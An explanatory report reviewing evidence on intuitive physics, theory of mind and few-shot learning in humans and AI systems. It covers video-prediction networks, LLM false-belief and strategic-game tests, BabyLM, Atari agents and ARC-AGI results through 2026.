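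Thomas Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models, and that using it doesn't require believing the brain is optimal. Individual models can still fail. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others replied to Marcus and Davis in 2015 that they had principled reasons for their modelling choices and that their results were robust. Chater defends using probability to model people, although he doubts that they have coherent theories.

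Researchers can answer the charge that they fit their models after the fact by fixing a model's parameters and then testing it on new questions. Battaglia and colleagues partly did this when they kept the same perceptual blur for new questions about the towers. The inverse-planning experiments with mazes did worse, because different versions of the program performed best in different experiments. The charge is therefore justified for some models and not for others, and readers can tell which only from the details of each study.

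Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020 that the error in the Linda problem, which seems to refute Bayesian thinking, comes from Bayesian reasoning with too few samples. On their account, people imagine a few cases, count them, and pull the result towards 50% because a small sample is unreliable. In a simple version, they act as if they had also seen one extra success and one extra failure. If an event has a 30% chance and someone imagines 18 cases, their average estimate is (5.4 + 1) / 20 = 32%. If a conjunction has a 25% chance but is harder to imagine, and they manage only three cases, the average is (0.75 + 1) / 5 = 35%. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation of the physical errors, but say it remains to be seen whether it can also account for everything else known about intuitive physics.

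Accounts like this belong to a wider approach called resource rationality, which asks how best to use limited time and mental effort. If each simulation of a tower gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time, of five 84%, and of seven 87%. Each extra pair of simulations helps less than the last, so it makes sense to stop after a few when there is something else to do. Many human errors look more reasonable on this view. But it also gives researchers another number to adjust, the penalty for thinking longer, and unless they measure that penalty separately, they face the same criticism as before.

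### Too symbolic or not symbolic enough

Hansen and colleagues rejected explicit symbols because they thought rules handle context badly. In the same set of commentaries, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner, by contrast, agreed with Lake and colleagues that people rely on structured descriptions of how things are related, and that deep networks needed far too many examples. But they thought a physics engine was the wrong kind of structure because it works with exact quantities. In their view, people reason about physics qualitatively and learn largely by analogy.

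For example, someone who sees water running into a bath faster than it drains knows, without numbers or simulation, that the level will rise. They can apply the same idea to a bank account, since money going in and out has the same relation to the balance. This kind of reasoning works well with the missing information that Davis and Marcus worry about, but less well with conflicting influences. If the tap is running and the plug is out, knowing that one raises the level and the other lowers it isn't enough to tell whether the level will rise or fall. People's judgements of block towers also vary smoothly with how precarious the tower is, and a model that stores only qualitative relations would struggle to match them.

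Behavioural evidence alone may never show whether people think in symbols. In Lake and Baroni's experiment with the invented language, a network without explicit symbols predicted people's answers about as well as a symbolic model did.

### What engineers need from psychology

Most of these claims don't have to be true of people for someone to build a capable machine. People learn a great deal from few examples, however they do it, which shows that such learning is possible. EMPA learned video games quickly, whether or not human players mentally represent anything like its rules. But if people turned out to rely mainly on remembered examples, that would weaken the argument that machines should have explicit models because people do. Explicit models would then have to be justified by their performance alone.

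An accurate account of people matters much more for a machine that has to predict them. A robot stacking boxes in a shop might correctly calculate that a pile is stable and still frighten customers who expect it to fall. To avoid this, the robot needs to know what people will expect, including their mistakes, though it could learn this from their behaviour without copying how they think.

Bass and colleagues suggest that AI systems could save computation by copying human shortcuts, such as using few samples, simpler shapes and only the relevant objects. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar system, which balances simulation against rules of thumb to improve accuracy and reduce computation. But these shortcuts may not suit a machine. People have limited time and attention, while a crane's control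 system can usually simulate everything near the load.

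## What trained networks grasp of objects and minds

Lake and colleagues doubted in 2017 that gradient descent alone could give a generic network general concepts of objects and minds. At the time, nobody had trained a network on a million hours of video or on most of the internet. Researchers have since given networks trained at that scale many of the tests that psychologists use with babies and children. The networks often do well on a simple version of a test and much worse on a harder one, so the details of each test matter a great deal.

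### Surprise at impossible events

A network that predicts video can take a violation-of-expectation test without answering any questions. Researchers show it two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and compare its prediction errors. They count the pair as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) used videos of impossible events to test a network's grasp of five ideas about objects: they persist, move along continuous paths, don't pass through one another, keep properties such as their shape, and don't change direction without cause. In one video, a ball rolls behind a pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing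 possible ones together. Every pair of neighbouring frames also occurs in a possible video, so a network can't detect the impossible event from a sudden jump.

Their network, PLATO, represents a scene as a set of objects, tracks each one and predicts what it will do next. After training equivalent to 28 hours of visual experience, its prediction errors were larger for the impossible videos than for the possible ones in all five categories. Two comparison networks that represented the whole scene as a single code did no better than chance, although one of them had about four million more adjustable numbers than PLATO. This supports the idea that a learner needs to represent objects individually. But the researchers gave PLATO outlines showing which pixels belonged to which object in every frame, whereas a baby has to work that out.

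Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave their network no such help in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested Meta's V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns by predicting summaries of the hidden parts of ordinary video. On IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, it picked out the impossible video 98% of the time. It scored 66% on a second test, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel-lab. A network that predicts pixels and two LLMs that accept video, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

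Untrained networks are a fairer baseline than chance (50%), because some impossible videos are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. On GRASP's videos about support, untrained networks averaged 58%. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on the same videos, so it had clearly learned something. For every type of violation in a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online.

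V-JEPA learned from video alone, so it cannot have picked up the idea of an object from human writing, as an LLM might. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Their evidence is good for objects that vanish, jump or change shape, but poor for objects that affect one another, because the smaller V-JEPA did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Babies notice violations of solidity within their first six months. The researchers suggest that the network may do poorly because objects interact too rarely in the training videos, or because it receives too few frames per second to follow a collision.

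### Harder scenes and a child's view

With IntPhys nearly solved, Meta researchers made a harder successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a game engine to create realistic scenes with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and often a moving camera. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in its way, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible only when the brick is there, so the ball's movement alone does not show whether a video is possible.

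| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video predictor | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

Chance is 50% in both columns, and the models' scores come from their best runs. V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% suggests that what it had learned about hidden objects was too narrow to work in more realistic scenes. But part of the problem may be memory, because V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, while these videos last about ten and often hide objects for longer than earlier tests did. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports somewhat better results from decoders trained to read the answer from networks' internal activity, but their scores of 55% to 68% are still far below people's.

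In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether online video is the wrong material to learn from. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. Three comparison networks scored 52 to 54%, including V-JEPA 2, which had trained on over a million hours of video.

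Every network scored close to chance, so this experiment can't show whether a child's view is better or worse training data than online video. The footage was also limited to at most 194 hours per child, about a fifth of the time a four-month-old has been awake. Su and colleagues suspect that vision alone is not enough in any case, and that children learn partly by connecting what they see with how they move.

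The same network was right about 80% of the time on PLATO's easier test, the videos about continuous paths. But when Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, counted prediction errors only where and when the impossible event became visible, its score fell to 54%. Most of its apparent success had come from prediction errors elsewhere in the video.

The correction can also raise the score, as it did for the original V-JEPA, which went from about 68% to 73% on the same videos. But on the videos about swerving, none of the four networks that Xu and Cai tested reached 50% by either method, whereas PLATO had succeeded in all five categories. Representing objects separately still seems to help on this test, although PLATO also had the advantage of being given the outlines and trained on similar animations.

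### Learning by doing and by drill

Questions about block towers allow a more direct comparison with people. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five models 100 photographs of real wooden towers and asked whether each was stable. OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than chance, though Claude's margin was small enough to be luck. The other three did no better than guessing. People averaged only 65.6%, so these photographs are hard to judge.

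Schulze Buschoff and other members of the same team later tested whether a model learns more from trying things out. In the 2026 experiments on shifting blocks, they also trained a model to judge whether computer-generated towers would stand. A version that learned by trial and error scored 94% on new pictures of the same kind, and one that learned from correct answers scored 97%. On the photographs of real towers, they scored 60% and 59% respectively.

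With 100 photographs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so those last two scores are hard to distinguish from either guessing or human performance. The failure with the block on the floor is clearer evidence that the training had not taught a general rule. Trial and error gave no consistent advantage, but in most of the experiments the model gave a single answer and received a reward, without ever seeing a tower fall as a result. A version with several moves, where the model did see the results of earlier ones, transferred no better. Both versions gave much poorer feedback than a child gets from playing with blocks.

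Developers can also train a network on object permanence directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 programs that animate objects being hidden, dropped or blocked, and used them to make 1.5 million training videos. They had 20 people compare videos from 14 models without knowing which model made each video. The model they trained came third, close behind two commercial systems. The gap in ratings implies that people would prefer a commercial system's video to theirs about 56% of the time.

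However, the test videos came from the same 150 programs as the training videos. The ranking shows that training works on familiar kinds of scene, but not whether the model could handle unfamiliar ones.

### Small differences that change the outcome

By late 2026, some general-purpose models could predict simple physical outcomes well. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one picture, a box might stick out past the edge of a table by slightly less than half its width, and in the other by slightly more. A model scores only if it gets both outcomes right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time and giving the same answer twice would always fail.

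The researchers gave the first frame to 11 video generators and had two Gemini models judge what happened in each video. They also asked Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's leading models, to predict the outcome in words. The table shows results for the more realistic half of the pairs. Most of those pictures were edited photographs or staged synthetic images.

| Method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Best video generator | 31.3% |
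| Best video generator, told the outcome | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering from the picture | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | 93.3% |

On the simulated pairs, no video generator got more than 5.3% right. The generators usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, and larger or newer ones were little better. They could mostly draw a box falling when told it would fall, but failed to work out whether it would. A network can evidently learn to produce realistic video without learning which details decide what happens. This is evidence against the idea that networks will learn physics by generating pixels. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's approach, because none of the 11 generators was a joint-embedding model.

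Gemini 4 Argon did far better, except near the tipping point. On a finely graded series of simulated scenes, it was right 74% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 38% of the time for the pictures closest to the tipping point. When it wrote code to measure the picture, it was right more than 99% of the time. People would probably struggle near the tipping point too, because they see positions only roughly, but Luo and colleagues report no human scores.

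Adding a physics engine after the model had measured the scene changed fewer than 1% of the predictions. The researchers take this to mean that physics is the easy part once the measurements are made. That is true when one quantity, such as an overhang, determines the outcome, but it does not seem to hold for Ferrara's domino scenes, where writing out the calculation considerably raised the scores of most leading models. Ten stacked blocks would probably need a simulation as well.

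### Beliefs in stories

Researchers usually test an LLM's intuitive psychology with written false-belief stories, asking where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported early successes on false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) also cites Kosinski for a score of 93% by the older GPT-3.5, and equates that with the level of a nine-year-old. GPT-4 is the stronger model, so the two figures almost certainly come from different tests or scoring rules, and a model's "age" means little unless these are specified.

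Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote the 2017 article, showed in 2023 how fragile such successes could be. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, still answered as if she would trust the label. It had apparently learned how such stories usually end without working out what the character could see.

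In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a much wider set of tasks. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other remarks not meant literally. But on the ToMBench test, GPT-4 scored about 10% below people, who scored 85.4%, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*. Accuracy also fell when a story involved what one character thinks another believes.

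Newer models handle the standard story almost perfectly. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a 2007 version that tests for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect what they expect others to believe. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had left the object, whether or not the prompt said where the object had gone. It showed no curse of knowledge, which makes it more accurate than people but less like them. The older GPT-4o assigned the correct container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

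Ullman's example helps show a weakness in GPT-5's result. The original container was the right answer in every condition, so a model could get a perfect score by always naming the place where the character left the object. A stronger test would include matched stories in which the character sees the object move. As with the paired pictures of boxes, a fixed answer would then get no credit.

### Beliefs in games and journeys

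Memorised answers are less likely to work in games against an opponent who adapts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had LLMs and people play an employee who chooses between working and shirking while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. The employer was a program that factored in what the employee might expect it to do, so an employee with any fixed habit would eventually lose points.

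GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points over 150 rounds, which was not reliably different from the 67 people's score. GPT-4.1 scored only 18.5 when it just chose a move, but 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1 could evidently do the necessary reasoning but often didn't unless prompted. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to more and less sophisticated opponents better than people did.

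These results are the best evidence so far that LLMs can use predictions about others, because the models had to act on those predictions. The comparison favored GPT-5 in one respect, since it could reason before each move while people had three or four seconds to choose. A player can also beat a program by finding patterns in its choices, without thinking of it as having beliefs. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the players' choices and found signs of reasoning about the opponent's expectations, but, as with Bayesian models of people, a good fit does not prove that a player reasoned that way.

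LLMs have done worse at inferring what someone wants from their movements, a task inverse planning does well. In a test published in January 2025, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed models pictures of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The route reveals which terrain the astronaut finds tiring and which packages are worth the effort. All the models' answers were only weakly related to people's. Most of the models also had trouble counting the packages, so they may not have perceived the scene correctly.

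### Why scores can mislead

That doubt about the astronaut applies to every test that uses pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models visual tasks, such as counting connected shapes, that require careful looking but no knowledge of physics. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people solved 96.1%. A model that has this much trouble with visual details could misjudge a tower even if it understood why towers fall. The jump in Gemini's accuracy when it measured pictures with code suggests that this happens.

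A model can also look better than it is when its training data overlaps with the test. The false-belief story is decades old, and LLMs have certainly been trained on many versions of it, along with explanations of the right answer. Changing the names and objects does not fully solve this, because the plot stays the same. Overlap is less of a worry for IntPhys 2, because the answers for 344 of its videos were withheld, and V-JEPA 2 scored about the same on those as on the rest.

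Models can also rely on general knowledge instead of what they see. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical answers about more than 3,300 videos and found that the models relied more on facts remembered from training than on the videos. A model that knows how fast a dropped ball usually falls could give a plausible speed without watching the ball.

Shortcuts are a related problem. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that models can partly solve many physics tests from an object's appearance or general patterns of motion. Matched pairs make this harder but don't always prevent it. Every video generator in the Flip Test did better on realistic pictures than on simulated ones, by 7 to 26 percentage points. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar visual cues, such as a cup hanging over an edge.

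A model's written answers can understate its abilities. Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's prediction errors but had to ask Gemini 1.5 Pro which video was impossible, so Gemini's score also depended on how well it could compare and describe two videos. In the block-tower experiments, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a tower would stand, even before any extra training, although the model's answers were poor.

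A decoder reading a model's internal activity could succeed even if the model didn't represent stability, because a few pixels along the middle of those pictures were enough to tell stable towers from unstable ones. Researchers would need to show that the model uses the decoded information, as they did in the Othello experiment.

### The 2017 prediction

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys is the clearest result against the prediction about physics. Without a built-in concept of objects, the network learned through gradient descent on ordinary video to distinguish many possible events from impossible ones.

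Lake and colleagues called for general concepts and proposed testing for them in changed situations. By that standard, most evidence from networks trained on video still supports their doubts. V-JEPA did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video, scored less than four percentage points higher. The video generators failed when a difference of a few millimetres changed the outcome. These results cannot prove that more data will never be enough, and a network with a longer memory might do much better without a built-in concept of an object.

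Gemini 4 Argon is a stronger challenge. It predicted outcomes correctly across 15 kinds of realistic scene, so general-purpose training can produce a useful ability to reason about physical events. But it learned partly from human writing, and Google may have trained it on similar problems. Its success is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that engineers must build in intuitive physics than against the claim that a network could not learn it the way an infant does.

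The prediction has held up less well for intuitive psychology. LLMs with no hand-written model of beliefs now pass the standard stories, and GPT-5, released in August 2025 and since overtaken, played strategic games at least as well as people. Ullman's transparent-bag test supported the prediction in 2023, but the model it tested is now several generations old. It is still unclear how general the ability is, because models might pass the newest story tests by using simple rules, and the tests with pictures used old models. Because the successful models were trained on human writing, their results also show little about whether a network could discover the idea of belief by watching people.

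Engineers care less about where the knowledge comes from than whether it works. In physics, explicit measurements still helped, raising Gemini's accuracy on the finely graded scenes from 74% to over 99%. Supporters of the structured approach could cite this as evidence that a machine should represent positions and sizes explicitly, though supporters of scaling could reply that Gemini wrote the measuring program itself.

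## How much data and how many examples machines now need

People who complain that machines need too much data may mean the total amount a learner takes in over its lifetime, which for an LLM is mostly its training set, or the number of examples an experienced learner needs to pick up one more task. The best LLMs still use vastly more language over a lifetime than people do, but by late 2026 they could learn some new tasks from as few examples as people, including in tests designed to expose a gap between the two.

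### A child's words and a model's

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 150,000 years to hear that many. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, was trained on about ten times as much text as Chinchilla.

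Children also learn from what they see. LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the size of a large LLM's training text. In later talks he used a tenth of that rate, which made the two amounts roughly equal. Neither figure is a good measure of how much a child can learn from sight, because most of what the eye receives is nearly the same from one moment to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason children need a trillion fewer words than LLMs.

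The BabyLM competitions test how well networks learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, including transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers test its understanding of short texts and its grammar, for instance by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "the blocks near the table fall" than to "the blocks near the table falls". Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that the winners of the first competition, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar therefore seems to require far less text than LLMs use. The result is much weaker evidence about factual knowledge and reasoning, which were not the main subject of the tests. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy sentences before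 harder ones, but this mostly did not help.

Networks can partly make up for limited data by using more computation. Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, found a strong relationship between how much computation entrants used in training and their models' average scores. One way to use more computation is to train on the same text repeatedly, which no child does. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. In the second competition, no model trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

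In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on what one child saw and heard. A boy in Australia wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking life, and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match each picture with the words spoken at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's videos, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On clean pictures of unfamiliar objects, its accuracy fell to 35%.

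So a network can begin to connect words to things without a built-in concept of an object, though this one fell far short of a two-year-old's vocabulary. The boy had a hundred times more experience than it did, so it is hard to say whether the method or the amount of data limited what the network learned. Bria Long and colleagues later collected 493 hours of head-camera video from a larger group of children. Networks trained on it improved with more data but still did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially on vision tasks. A network trained on head-camera video also scored no better than guessing on hard physics videos.

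### Evolution as earlier training

People often reply to these comparisons that a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, is the product of more than 500 million years of nervous system evolution. Pretraining might therefore correspond to evolution as well as to childhood, which is why Karpathy has called it "crappy evolution".

Evolution has to pass on its results through the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly 450 times as much, and most of the genome does not describe the brain. A genome therefore cannot list the strengths of the brain's trillions of connections or store anything close to the contents of a library. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019.

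Zador argued that evolution contributes compact rules for wiring a brain, which can fit in a genome and let animals learn quickly or not need to learn at all. Convolution shows how much a short rule can do, because one reused filter can replace millions of weights. A genome also has room for a good learning method and for signals that direct a baby's attention to faces and voices. Evolution therefore looks more like researchers designing a network and its training than like pretraining on a trillion words.

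Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a further objection in a 2025 interview. Evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, both far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He thinks this suggests that people have a better way of learning. Older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, surely help with the new subjects, so people may still have an inherited advantage. But the objection makes it unlikely that this advantage consists of stored knowledge about each subject.

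### Characters and Frostbite again

The two challenges that Lake and colleagues set out in 2017 are mostly about the second quantity, the examples or practice needed to learn one new task. Progress on them has been uneven.

When Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reviewed the character tasks in 2019, neural networks had become better at recognising a character from one example, but mostly on easier versions of the test. On the original version, a popular kind of network still made errors 13.7% of the time, about three times as often as people. Researchers had made less progress on dividing characters into strokes, drawing new versions and inventing new characters. In 2020 Reuben Feinman and Lake built a hybrid that draws one stroke at a time, using neural networks to choose each stroke based on the drawing so far. It could do all of these tasks, and its recognition error rate was 5.7%, not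 far above people's.

Victor Boutin and colleagues found in 2023 that diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, had begun to approach human performance at drawing new versions of a character from one example. The models' drawings were still less original and harder to recognise than people's. All these systems were trained on other drawings, so their results don't show what a general-purpose model can do with an unfamiliar alphabet.

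Game-playing agents improved more. A standard test called Atari 100k lets an agent make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the agent gets just under two hours of play per game, about as long as DeepMind's professional tester practised. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the results of its moves and uses those predictions to plan. Its median score across the games was 109%, on a scale where random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. Two years later a system called BBF reached a similar level without planning, by training a larger network many times on the same experience.

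Frostbite itself has been harder. After two hours, EfficientZero scored about 7% of the professional's total and BBF about 55%. Both did better than the DQN had in the same time, but far worse than the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper. These agents start from nothing and learn one game at a time, so their progress is impressive, but they would still need retraining for each new goal.

### Puzzles made to measure learning

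François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it starts with, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. His ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are meant to require only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or simple counting.

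Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and a new grid to transform by the same rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives "remove everything except the largest structure" as a typical rule. A tiny invented puzzle of that kind, with letters for colours, might look like this:

```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid
RR..B    RR...       R..GG    ...GG       .R.BB
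RR..B -> RR...       ...GG -> ...GG       .R.BB -> ?
.....    .....       ...G.    ...G.       .R..B
```

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the leftmost shape or the largest shape. The second example rules out the first two. In the new grid, the blue shape covers five squares and the red one covers three, so only the blue shape should remain.

The second version, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The model scores below come from *Results* and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, both by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

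| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% | – |
| Cost of DeepSeek's answers | $0.02 per puzzle | $0.04 per puzzle | – |
| People | about 64% on average | about 60% on average | every game solved by someone |

The human averages are only roughly comparable with the models' scores because the two come from different sets of puzzles. The averages also understate what people can do as a group, since every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least some people with no special training.

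The cost per puzzle has fallen even faster than scores have risen. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle. DeepSeek's model scored higher 19 months later at a ten-thousandth of the price. In the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI with no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

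### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The third version was solved in less than a year. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model scored 0.37% when the test came out. The scoring was deliberately harsh. A model's score on a level was the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. If a person needed 20 actions and a model needed 40, the model got (20/40)² = 25%.

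The human standard was at first the second-best of ten players. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this rewarded luck and announced a standard closer to typical play, the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, out of about 500 members of the public tested. The change makes a high score somewhat easier to get, but it can explain little of a rise from under 1% to almost 100%.

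ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had beaten the human median on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Astra's score depended heavily on what the software preserved between moves. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which passes on only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserves its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with OpenAI's software. With the standard software it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

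The higher figure is the better comparison with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said he considers such settings fair if they are available to everyone and nobody developed them for the test. Software written for particular games is different, because it may not help with others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

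As it played, Astra noted objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand, along with plans several steps long. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to search a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. Tsividis and colleagues designed EMPA to do something close to this, but nobody had given Astra a language for describing games. Astra's approach supports Lake and colleagues' claim that building a model of the rules is a good way to learn quickly, and counts against the idea that engineers have to build in the means of doing so.

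### Whether it counts as few-shot learning

These models may owe part of their success to training on similar puzzles rather than to learning from a few examples. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Cognizant's network, with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data and still solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles, but only about 17% of the second version's. Practice with the format therefore seems enough to solve much of the first version, without general knowledge.

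The evidence on the third version is more mixed. Claude Opus 5, released after the games became public, scored 30.2% in July, when the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was level with two other models and improved much less on its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

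A model that has practised on similar tasks is still doing few-shot learning when it finds the rule of a new puzzle from two or three examples. The people in the tests had probably practised too, by playing video games. But the range of tasks a model has practised limits how far the ability extends. Lake and Baroni's network, for instance, failed completely when the responses had to be longer than those it had practised. A high score on ARC is therefore good evidence of few-shot learning on puzzles like ARC's, but weaker evidence of it on kinds of task the model has never practised.

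Long computation is a weaker objection. Chollet defines intelligence by how much experience a learner needs, and thinking longer about the same three examples adds none. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts a player's actions but not the reasoning between them. Cost still matters to anyone who wants to use the system. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, since the whole benchmark has 135 games. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. The cost of solving the puzzles fell so fast that this gap may not last.

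Some systems need very little computation. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that looks for the shortest rule to explain a puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. This is about a thousandth of what DeepSeek's model cost, so built-in knowledge can make a system much more efficient, but the program solved far fewer puzzles.

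### What people still do better

People's clearest remaining advantage over machines is that they need less data in total. According to Transformer, a learner driver in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. No plausible correction would close this gap, although the comparison overstates it. The learner has already spent years watching traffic and moving around, and Waymo did not need every one of those miles to learn to drive.

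People also cope with tasks that have no fixed rules or clear goal. Someone starting a new job, for example, has to learn what their manager wants, even though the manager may not have decided yet. The ARC-AGI-3 games always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a definite goal, so ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

The other advantage is that human learning lasts. Someone who plays Frostbite for 20 minutes will probably still be better at it next week. An LLM can learn a game's rules from its input, but its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation without what it learned unless software has saved it. Developers can have a model keep notes and read them later, which works well for facts, such as which customer wants invoices on Mondays, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

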